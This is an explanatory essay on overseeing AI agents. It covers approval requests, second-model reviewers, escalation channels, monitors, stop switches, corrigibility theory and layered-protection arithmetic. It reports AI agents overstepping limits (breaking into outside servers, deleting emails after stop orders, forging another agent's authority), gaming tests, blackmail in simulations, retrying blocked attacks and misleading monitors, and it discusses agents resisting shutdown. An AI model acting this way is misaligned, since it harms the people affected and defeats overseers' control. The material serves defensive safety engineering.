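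Sometimes a reviewer needs to correct a request before approving it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says Amazon's agent platform lets a person confirm an action or take control and change its details. With the second option, the creator of search-exp-11 could extend the backup and allow the deletion.

Poor approval requests are also unfair to the approver. If a reviewer clicks through 10,000 prompts and the agent deletes the wrong machine, the log records that the reviewer approved the deletion. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. It is fair to hold an approver responsible for a decision only if they had the time and information to judge it and could refuse without being penalised for the delay.

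A company can check whether its approvers can realistically catch bad requests by adding a few harmless test requests that they ought to refuse. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. If approvers miss most of the tests, the company should reduce or redesign its approval requests before blaming anyone.

### Permits, second signatures and the right to stop

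Industrial permits to work usually cover a whole job. In the United States, before workers enter a dangerous confined space such as a tank, a supervisor signs a permit that lists the space, the reason for entry, the people going in, the hazards and the precautions. The permit lasts no longer than the job requires, and the supervisor cancels it if conditions become unsafe.

The company could likewise issue one permit for task 812 that lists 19 machines and expires on Friday, and the policy program would block any deletion outside it. People seem to think harder about approving a whole task than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that they are reading the plans.

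A permit can fail when the person relying on it sees only part of the situation. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a pump's relief valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That night another pump failed, and the crew started the first one. They knew about the permit for work on the pump but not the separate permit for its valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Hossain and colleagues describe the same problem with agents, where a reviewer can approve a step without knowing how earlier steps changed its consequences.

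The most serious actions can require approval from two people instead of one. For work with nuclear weapons, the US military requires two authorised people, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. A second person who approves without checking adds little protection. When the company has to delete a backup by hand, the second approval should come from someone who can check independently that another copy exists. The agent shouldn't choose either approver or write the explanation they read.

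Stop-work authority gives any worker the right to halt a job that looks unsafe without first having to prove it. The company can similarly let every engineer place a hold that the agent can't remove on any machine. Stopping an agent that has already started is a separate problem, because someone has to notice in time.

### Review by a second model

A second model can review every request without fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses one in Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request based on the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effects.

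In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer checked the other 720, which would otherwise have interrupted a person. The reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. In the experiment with paid testers, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns control to a person. Inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and deleting jobs running on hundreds of processors.

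Such reviewers are better at detecting dangerous commands than at judging whether the user allowed them. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overreached, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but classified something the user had said as permission. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

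*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this weakness on tasks similar to the cleanup agent's, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 80% for Qwen Code's and 93% for Codex's. Stronger models did not consistently help, because 132 of the 143 actions broke limits that did not appear in the user's request or the results of earlier steps.

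When Yang and colleagues added a sentence specifying whose files the agent could delete, and in which environment and project, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. The agents improved too, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. The researchers took the added limits from the benchmark's answer key, so a company that writes its own limits less exactly should expect smaller gains.

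The cleanup agent's policy program already enforces limits like these more reliably than a model would. A second model is more useful for evidence the program can't interpret. If a machine's notes include "resume after leave", the model could send the request to a person even though the machine meets every condition for deletion.

OpenAI also tested its auto-review system on records from the Hugging Face attack, during which the system had not been active. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging because the attack took many steps, and stopping an early one might have ended a run. But OpenAI did not publish the number of runs tested or the rate of false alarms. The test also used fixed records, whereas live agents would have reacted to each denial, possibly by trying another route.

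Auto-review might also have missed the start of the trouble, when agents built their first message board, because it examines calls that need extra permissions and the agents used a credential OpenAI had given them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that strategically hides its intent. A reviewer may also share weaknesses with the agent it checks, especially if both run on similar models. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

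### Letting the agent ask for review

An agent can also ask for a decision when it meets a problem it has no authority to solve. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) tested this with measures companies use to keep trusted employees from harming them. The test used a simulation from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which an agent reading company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which the agent could use to blackmail him.

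Gomez ran 66,600 samples across 10 models. Without any countermeasure, the models attempted blackmail in 38.7% of cases on average. When they could escalate through an externally governed channel that promised a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.2%. Adding a compliance bulletin to the agent's email lowered it further, to 0.85%.

The large sample makes these averages precise, but it mostly repeats one situation. Anthropic calls such scenarios artificial and thinks any of them is unlikely to occur exactly as written. The escalation channel also suits this scenario unusually well, because the agent faces an imminent shutdown and a pause removes the urgency. The channel wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a machine it wrongly believes is unused, because the agent would see no problem to escalate.

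Tests suggest that escalation also reduces other kinds of misconduct, though by varying amounts. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tests that they can pass only by cheating. When agents could stop and flag the task for a person, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises a test by Gomez in which giving eight models a way to report problems reduced reward hacking from 23.6% to 15.0%. Adding a written policy against reward hacking reduced it to 5.3%.

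An escalation channel cut misconduct by about 97% in the blackmail simulation but by only about 36% in the reward-hacking test. Operators can reasonably expect some benefit, but they would have to measure the size of that benefit on their own tasks. The channel is still an administrative control because the agent has to choose to use it.

It also needs someone with the authority to act on what the agent reports. If the cleanup agent finds it can't reach its savings target by deleting unused machines, it should be able to stop and report this. The platform team can confirm the figures, but only the head of engineering can change the target.

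## Detecting a departure and stopping the agent

An agent that deletes the wrong machines without detecting a problem won't ask for help, so a person or another system has to stop it before the losses become unacceptable.

### How much time there is

Process engineers call the time available to respond to a fault the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows "if the safety function is not performed". Detecting the fault, deciding what to do and stopping the process must together take less time than that.

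Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimated it for faults in a petrochemical plant with a simple formula:

process safety time = (dangerous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

One compressor could tolerate gas at 120°C, and its alarm sounded at 80°C. If the temperature climbed by 5°C a minute, the control-room staff would have eight minutes to detect the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. An industry guideline recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults, all of which left much less time, and concluded that an alarm would not work as a layer of protection in these cases. Such a process needs a trip, a device that stops it automatically when a measurement passes a limit.

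The same calculation works for an agent if the operator first decides how much loss is tolerable. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, but the speed, about 468 files a second, is plausible for a computer. If the developer could tolerate losing 10,000 files, the process safety time would be about 21 seconds, but it would be zero if losing even one important file was unacceptable.

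OpenAI's new rule for its own research allows much longer. Its monitors are connected to a system that should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If a page also takes the full 30 minutes to arrive, an hour could pass before the pause, and the file deletion would have finished in the first two minutes.

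An hour would have been enough in the Hugging Face attack, because agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. OpenAI's 30-minute limit happens to match the top of the range in the chemical guideline, but the guideline sets the minimum time that designers should leave for people to respond, whereas OpenAI limits how long people may spend deciding. An operator needs both figures, because a deadline for deciding doesn't help if the harm happens sooner.

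### What only a trip can stop

| Harm | Time from the first sign to the harm | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One request deletes a database and its backups | None once the request runs | A check before the request runs |
| An agent deletes 48,000 files one after another | 103 seconds for all of them | An automatic trip during the run |
| Agents go from internet access to another company's servers | About 76 hours | A person with the authority to end the run |
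| The cleanup agent switches off a machine that somebody needs | 100 days before deletion | The engineer who misses the machine |

Only automatic controls can deal with the harms in the top two rows. A trip that reacts to an action's result is too late to stop a single destructive request, but it can limit a long series of actions, such as bulk deletion or a mass email, that would finish before a person read the alert.

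*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) describes a rule of thumb that a trip should respond within half the process safety time. The response time includes the time taken by the sensor, the logic that interprets its signal, and the part that acts, such as a valve. The margin allows for equipment that slows with age. Dearden calculates that the rule covers a response time that grows by about 7% a year for ten years, a rate he considers disconcertingly high for a well-designed trip.

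In the file example, half of the 21 seconds is about ten seconds. A program that reads the deletion log every two seconds, and kills the process within one second of seeing too many deletions, would limit the loss to about 1,400 files at most. That is within the tolerable loss, and the developer could restore the files from a backup. A monitor that responds promptly when it watches ten agents may slow down when it watches a thousand. An operator should therefore regularly use a harmless test to measure the full response time, from the first suspicious action until the agent can no longer act.

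After its own incidents, Anthropic built an automatic stop that uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious ones. The classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Ending the task matters because some agents keep trying after an action is blocked. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 break-in with the reviewer it uses in Claude Code, which denies individual actions but lets the agent continue. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block. These were small experiments, and Anthropic believes the reviewer would usually have stopped the attack. Still, an operator who can't predict how an agent will respond to a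 block is safer if detecting a departure ends the run.

### What to monitor

Monitoring can start with the agent's actions, which the harness already records, but an action can look acceptable in its setting. In the same replays, the reviewer would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an unreleased research model's. Anthropic suspects that this model's run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the reviewer's instructions allowed. A monitor for a test therefore needs information on which systems are in scope, as Anthropic now recommends to outside testers.

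Network traffic gives evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent reports about itself. The alert of 27 June at OpenAI came from a tool that detected something scanning the internal network. Traffic can also mislead, since a message to an approved service looks legitimate even if the agent is using that service to reach somewhere else. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception, which could include a fake credential that no legitimate task would use. Such a tripwire should cause few false alarms, but it catches nothing unless an agent touches it.

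An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but the evidence on whether to show this reasoning to a monitor is mixed. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the model's repeated assertions that its environment was simulated also persuaded the monitor. The research model gave the opposite result, as the monitor would have caught that incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it.

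An operator can run two monitors, one that sees the agent's reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigate if either raises an alarm. This reduces the influence of the agent's excuses while still using its admissions, but it produces more false alarms. It also relies on models continuing to write down what they are doing. Anthropic avoids training models on how their reasoning looks, because this could teach them to hide it, but in spring 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs.

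OpenAI says its current monitor, had it been running, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. If this is correct, the attack could have been prevented without better sandboxes, because a day is far longer than the new rule needs.

However, OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after the attack, and a monitor should do well on the case that prompted its redesign. The company also acknowledges that it made its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". It doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the live monitor, or how many false alarms the monitor would have raised that week. A more convincing test would use incidents the monitor's developers had never seen. A page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run, which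 the staff on call on 27 June did not do.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor usually gives each action a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it miss fewer dangerous actions but interrupt more legitimate ones. Adding a second check to review the alarms has the opposite effect.

Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code shows the size of the trade-off between false alarms and missed overreaches. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's tests, the reviewer's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real overreaches. Adding a second stage to check the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

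Suppose the same rates applied to the cleanup agent's original 10,000 deletion calls a year, of which ten were wrong.

| Setting | Wrong deletions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | About 9 of 10 | 849 | 1 in 92 |
| Both stages | About 8 of 10 | 40 | 1 in 6 |

The company would catch about one more machine a year in exchange for more than 800 extra false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm does. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm it would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping legitimate work, then stopping makes sense when

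*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a departure would cause $5,000 of harm and a needless stop costs $50, the company should stop the agent whenever the chance of a departure exceeds about 1%. After a first-stage alarm, that chance is one in 92, or about 1.1%, so even these alarms would justify an automatic pause.

People can't keep up with that many alarms. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, a lightning strike disrupted the plant on 24 July 1994, and liquid built up unnoticed in a vessel for hours. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes how two workers in the control room faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The company with the cleanup agent could use the sensitive setting to pause single deletions automatically, and page a person only when both stages agree.

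*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, recommends that every alarm have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An alarm that reads "Unusual agent activity" doesn't meet the first condition if the person on call doesn't know what to do about it. A more useful alarm would read "Agent requested a credential outside task 812; withdraw its permission, then investigate."

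People who see repeated false alarms can also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Under OpenAI's pause rule, which addresses the same weakness, staff who have doubts about a run must now stop it unless they can establish that nothing is wrong.

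### Who may order a stop

A pause rule works only if the person paged has the authority to pause the agent. OpenAI now lets the people it pages end the relevant experiments, and it is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers within a short period.

Restarting an agent should require more authority than stopping it. A needless stop usually wastes only some computing time, so the company with the cleanup agent can let any engineer stop it. A premature restart can repeat the incident, so the platform team should restart the agent only after the head of engineering has approved an explanation of what went wrong. Stop orders also have to come through a channel that identifies the sender. Agents on OpenAI's message board accepted a "GO" from another agent that had no authority to give it, and an agent could just as easily forge an order to stop another agent's work.

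Authority to stop agents is also of little use if nobody knows everything that is running. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind the attack was shut down. On 29 July, the company found another saved version from that family still in use and shut it down. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. Before an incident, an operator could build a list of its running agents and test it by asking staff to stop every copy of a harmless agent.

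### A stop order from a phone

An agent's owner can have full authority over it and still fail to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue's agent began deleting emails from her real inbox after losing her instruction to wait for approval. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she repeatedly ordered it to stop. She was using her phone, but the agent was running on a Mac mini desktop computer, so she had to run to it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she had killed all the processes on that machine.

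Reports differ on the damage. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) states that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete emails. In all three accounts, the agent carried on after Yue objected.

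A stop order typed into a chat is another instruction to the model. The harness may hold it until the current batch of actions ends, or the model may receive it and continue. Either could have happened here. Killing the processes worked because it didn't require the model to process or follow an instruction. In workplace safety terms, Yue's messages were an administrative control and the kill command was an engineering control, which she couldn't use from her phone.

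The harness could have given Yue a stop button on her phone that suspended the agent's processes directly. A second button could have revoked the agent's access to the mailbox through the email provider, in case the harness failed. Her weeks of trials in a small test inbox apparently gave her no reason to look for such a button. A trial should therefore include stopping the agent mid-task, from wherever its owner is likely to be.

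### A run that could not end itself

In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task but couldn't, because Anthropic had misconfigured its harness. The task was to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of data. The model accidentally gave the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model detected this and issued a command to abort, but the command failed. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

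Between those attempts, it looked for other ways to finish. It found a route to the internet and reached a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation, then used a password stored there to become an administrator. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The session ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

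The model is still partly responsible. It never questioned in its recorded reasoning whether it was authorised to attack those systems, and it could have stayed idle until its budget ran out. But if the first abort command had worked, the run would have ended before the model reached anyone else's machine. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because of the model's attempts to quit.

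Those attempts would also have been an excellent trigger for an alarm. A monitor can detect, without any judgement, that an agent has issued the abort command and is still running a minute later. An operator can also test whether the abort command works by giving the agent an unsolvable task before the real one and checking that the run ends when the agent gives up. Anthropic already advises outside testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution, but a task can become impossible halfway through, as this one did.

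Safety equipment in older industries also fails when needed. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a level sensor failed, so no alarm warned staff that a petrol tank was filling up. A separate switch should have shut off the flow automatically, but it failed too. The tank overflowed, and the fuel exploded. Akintoye and Harrow use the case to argue for careful design of alarms and automatic shutoffs. An AI agent's abort command could also fail when needed, so operators have little reason to trust one that hasn't been tested.

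### A safe state for a half-finished task

Stopping an agent is useful only if it leaves things in a safe state, where the stopped system causes no further harm. For a large electric motor, this usually means cutting the power. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* points out that this would be wrong for an aeroplane in flight. Stopping an agent halfway through a change can be similarly unsafe.

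If someone kills an agent after it pays a supplier but before it records the payment in a separate system, the records will still show an unpaid bill, and the next run may pay it again. Anthropic's log of agents' misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a production database. Stopping a migration halfway could leave some tables in the old form and others in the new one, and programs that expect either form could fail.

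Databases have a partial remedy called a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the connection breaks before the transaction finishes, the database normally undoes the changes made so far. This doesn't help with the supplier, because the bank and the company's records don't share a transaction. For each point where the agent might be stopped, the operator needs to decide in advance whether to complete the work, undo it or leave it as it is.

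The order of the steps can make an agent much easier to stop safely. Because the cleanup agent is allowed to delete a machine only once a backup exists, almost any interruption leaves the data intact.

| When the stop arrives | What exists | Safe exit |
|---|---|---|
| During the backup | The machine and an incomplete copy | Keep the machine and discard the copy |
| After the backup but before the deletion request | The machine and a complete copy | Keep both |
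| After the request but before the reply | The copy, and perhaps the machine | Ask the cloud service whether the machine still exists |

The harness should carry out these exits using its own records. If the operator stopped the agent because its judgement was unreliable, asking it to clean up would give it another chance to do damage.

An operator needs two ways to stop an agent. An orderly stop refuses new actions and lets the harness finish or undo the current one within a time limit, say 30 seconds. An emergency stop immediately withdraws the agent's credentials and network access and freezes its sandbox. It may leave an action half-finished, so the operator should use it only when the agent is causing harm or an orderly stop has exceeded its time limit. Freezing the sandbox is better than deleting it because investigators may need its contents.

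Neither stop affects what the agent has already set up. At Hugging Face, agents installed a program that fetched new commands every five seconds, and it could have kept running after OpenAI stopped the agents that wrote it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material left behind by the earlier attack and used it to become administrators again. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories used for the agents' messages. An operator shouldn't consider the system safe until someone has looked for leftover programs, accounts and credentials, and removed them.

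This is where the comparison with a machine fails most clearly. A motor without power can't have started a second motor somewhere else.

### Whether an agent would accept a stop

Yue's agent may never have processed her orders, and the agent in the Claude run tried to quit, so neither case shows an agent protecting itself from shutdown. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid interruption, so theorists have asked how to design an agent that doesn't resist being shut down.

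*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an agent as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, despite the reasons an agent would ordinarily have to resist. In the paper's model, the agent acts, a person may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The designers reward it for its normal task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. If the agent expects 10 points for the task and 2 for shutting down, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. Raising the shutdown reward to 20 would instead give it a reason to get the button pressed.

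One proposed solution is to compensate the agent for exactly what it loses by shutting down. In this example, it would receive 8 extra points on shutdown and so expect 10 either way. Soares and colleagues showed that this removes the incentive to prevent or cause a press, but leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working or to make sure that any agents it creates shut down when it is pressed. If maintaining the button lowered its score by a tenth of a point, the agent would let the button break. None of the solutions they examined met all their requirements.

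The result assumes an agent that maximises a score its designers can write down, which fits a language model poorly. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) challenges a different assumption, that the agent must rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, while still preferring to do well for however long they run. Such an agent wouldn't give up anything to delay or hasten its shutdown. The proposal depends on whether training can reliably produce these unusual preferences.

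*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how interruptions affect an agent that learns from experience. Its example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Suppose the robot earns 6 points for sorting and 10 for fetching, but half the time it goes out to fetch, rain forces a person to carry it back inside and it earns nothing. Fetching then averages 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person meant to protect the robot from the rain but accidentally taught it to avoid the more valuable job.

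"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if it eventually learns what would be best without any interruptions. The paper proves that Q-learning, a common learning method, has this property under certain conditions. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, even if a person forces a different one. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions distort what it learns, but a small modification fixes this.

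The proof requires the agent to explore extensively over an unlimited time, and people must sometimes let it continue so that it can learn what would have happened without the interruption. The main objection is that the result concerns habits learned from repeated interruptions, whereas an agent that infers from general knowledge that being stopped would prevent it from finishing may resist the first time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) adds that interrupting one agent can change what the agents around it learn, and proposes removing interrupted steps from the experience the agents learn from.

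Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game*, where the agent is unsure what people want. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Imagine the cleanup agent is 90% sure that deleting a machine would save $100, but there is a 10% chance that it would destroy $600 worth of work. Acting immediately is worth

0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $600 = $30

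on average. If a person who knows the answer can stop the bad deletion, waiting is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90. An agent that wants what the person wants therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, and the reason comes from its own uncertainty.

The central result is that waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, provided that the person always chooses correctly and waiting costs nothing. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, waiting can lose this advantage. In this example, if the person is right with probability *p* in both cases, waiting is worth $150*p* − $60, which is more than acting immediately is worth only when *p* is above 60%. If a careless supervisor is right less often than that, the agent would calculate that it does better by ignoring the supervisor.

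The agent also becomes less willing to wait as it grows more certain. Ryan Carey's reply, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), is based on this point. If programmers make a mistake in the range of goals the agent considers possible, the agent can become confident in a wrong goal and treat an order to stop as uninformative. The operator most needs the order to work in that situation, so the operator should keep the switch in software that the agent can't change.

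## Estimating how much protection several layers give

The company with the cleanup agent now has several layers of protection, including a policy program, a weekly list that a person reads, backups, and a stop switch that the agent can't change. Any of them can fail. Chemical engineers use a short calculation to estimate how often all the layers will fail at once, and the answer tends to be reassuringly small. To trust it, they need to know how often each layer fails and whether the layers fail together. Both are harder to establish for AI agents than for valves and pumps.

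### A petrol tank with three layers

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) deals with one possible accident at a time. The analyst estimates how often something happens that would cause the accident if nothing intervened. Each such occasion is a demand on the layers. The analyst then multiplies by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it:

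loss frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

If the result is above a target the company set beforehand, the plant needs another layer or a better one. Dow Chemical and other companies developed the method in the 1990s, partly to decide which hazards needed a full risk assessment.

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, applies it to a petrol tank like the one that overflowed at Buncefield. A ship fills the tank about 50 times a year. About once in 200 fills, somebody opens the wrong valves and sends petrol to a tank that may already be full, which makes 0.25 errors a year. Three layers could still prevent an overflow: a high-level alarm that a control-room worker answers, a second worker who checks the level separately, and an automatic trip. Each fails one time in ten. An explosion on the scale of Buncefield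 also requires calm weather (3% of the time) and delayed ignition (80%), so the frequency is

0.25 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000006 a year

This is once in about 167,000 years, but the target is once in ten million years because an explosion could kill people outside the site. To meet that target, a new layer would have to fail no more than once in 60 demands.

The tank can overflow for four other reasons, and Chambers has seen many studies that considered only one cause. Adding all five gives 0.000022 a year, so the new layer can fail at most once in about 220 demands. One of the other causes is a stuck level gauge. The high-level alarm depends on the same gauge, so Chambers assumes the alarm fails in that case and sets its PFD to 1 instead of 0.1.

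Engineers sort the performance they require from a safety system into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs lists them for systems that face no more than one demand a year:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | At most 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | At most 1 in 100 demands |
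| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | At most 1 in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | At most 1 in 10,000 demands |

The petrol tank needs a SIL 2 system. The level also determines how rigorously the company has to design, test and maintain the system. Under the process industry standard from IEC (2003), an international standards body, ordinary control equipment that doesn't meet the standard may count as no better than one failure in ten. Engineers may combine a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system to meet a SIL 3 requirement, and the arithmetic works (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001) if the two fail independently. IEC advises companies to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because it is hard to achieve and maintain, and suggests they consider making the process inherently safer or adding other layers.

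### The cleanup agent on paper

Now that a script handles routine deletions, the company's agent makes 1,000 deletion calls a year. Suppose it gets two of them wrong. The policy program should refuse a wrong deletion, the person who reads the weekly list should notice it, and a backup should let the company restore the machine if both fail. If each layer fails in 5% of demands, the company can expect

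2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025 losses a year

or one in 4,000 years.

The company can also work backwards from the loss it would accept. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the required PFD as the tolerable rate of losses divided by the rate of demands. If the company could accept one loss a century, its layers together may fail in at most 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005 of demands. On paper, their combined PFD is 40 times lower than that.

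The figure of 0.05 is invented, and a safety regulator would probably reject it. Under IEC's rule for ordinary equipment, each layer would count as 0.1 at best, which raises the estimate to 0.002 losses a year. The weekly list protects even less if people approve it by habit. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers let through about 86% of the dangerous commands. Replacing 0.05 with 0.86 for that layer alone gives 0.0043 losses a year, 17 times the original estimate. The company would still lose a machine only about once in 230 years, provided the layers fail independently.

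### When one fault defeats several layers

The policy program looks up each machine in the cloud service's records, and the weekly list shows a person the same records. Suppose an update swaps the entries for search-04, which customers depend on, and search-test-04, which nobody needs. The program then finds search-04 listed as a test machine that has been off for 104 days and permits its deletion. The person reading the list sees the same entry and has no reason to object. Both layers work as designed, but they fail together because they rely on the same incorrect records.

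Suppose such a fault defeats both layers in 2% of demands, while each layer's overall failure rate stays at 5%. Let *q* be the chance that a layer fails when the shared fault is absent. Then

0.05 = 0.02 + 0.98*q*, so *q* ≈ 0.031

The program and the list both fail on a fraction 0.02 + 0.98*q*² ≈ 0.021 of demands. With two demands a year and a backup that fails independently 5% of the time, the company can expect 2 × 0.021 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0021 losses a year.

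The fault could also reach the backups. If the backup software uses the same records to decide which disks to copy, it will have backed up the wrong machine. All three layers then fail together in 0.02 + 0.98*q*³ of demands, which is just over 2%.

| What the shared fault defeats | Losses a year | One loss in about |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the layers are independent) | 0.00025 | 4,000 years |
| The policy program and the weekly list | 0.0021 | 480 years |
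| All three layers | 0.04 | 25 years |

The last estimate is 160 times the first, although each layer on its own fails in 5% of demands in every row. A company that tested its layers one at a time would get the same results in all three cases.

Once a fault can defeat every layer, improving the layers hardly helps. If the company cut each layer's failure rate from 5% to 3% without removing the shared fault, it would still expect 0.04 losses a year. Adding a fourth layer that didn't use the records would help much more. Even if that layer failed a third of the times it was needed, it would cut expected losses to about 0.013 a year. It could be an exported backup of every disk, regardless of what is recorded about the disk.

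*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme case. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion occasions if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they always failed together.

Real systems do have shared faults like this. At PocketOS, for example, one request removed both the data and its backups. OpenAI now says that security controls must be independent of one another. The IEC requires process plant designers to look for shared faults, such as material that could plug both a relief valve and the sensors.

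Even specialists miss dependencies between layers. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPA studies that fuel companies sent to the regulator HSE after Buncefield. Many failed to show that the layers were independent, and the same level gauge or controller often appeared in more than one layer. One company counted the failure of its gauge as a cause of overflow and then claimed credit for an alarm that relied on the same gauge. It also claimed separate credit for staff training and for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together made its estimated risk ten times smaller. The reviewers thought it should remove both of these credits.

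### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Having separate people build each layer can help avoid shared faults. Software engineers proposed this in the 1970s as N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the computer uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If the teams make different mistakes, two correct programs can outvote a faulty one.

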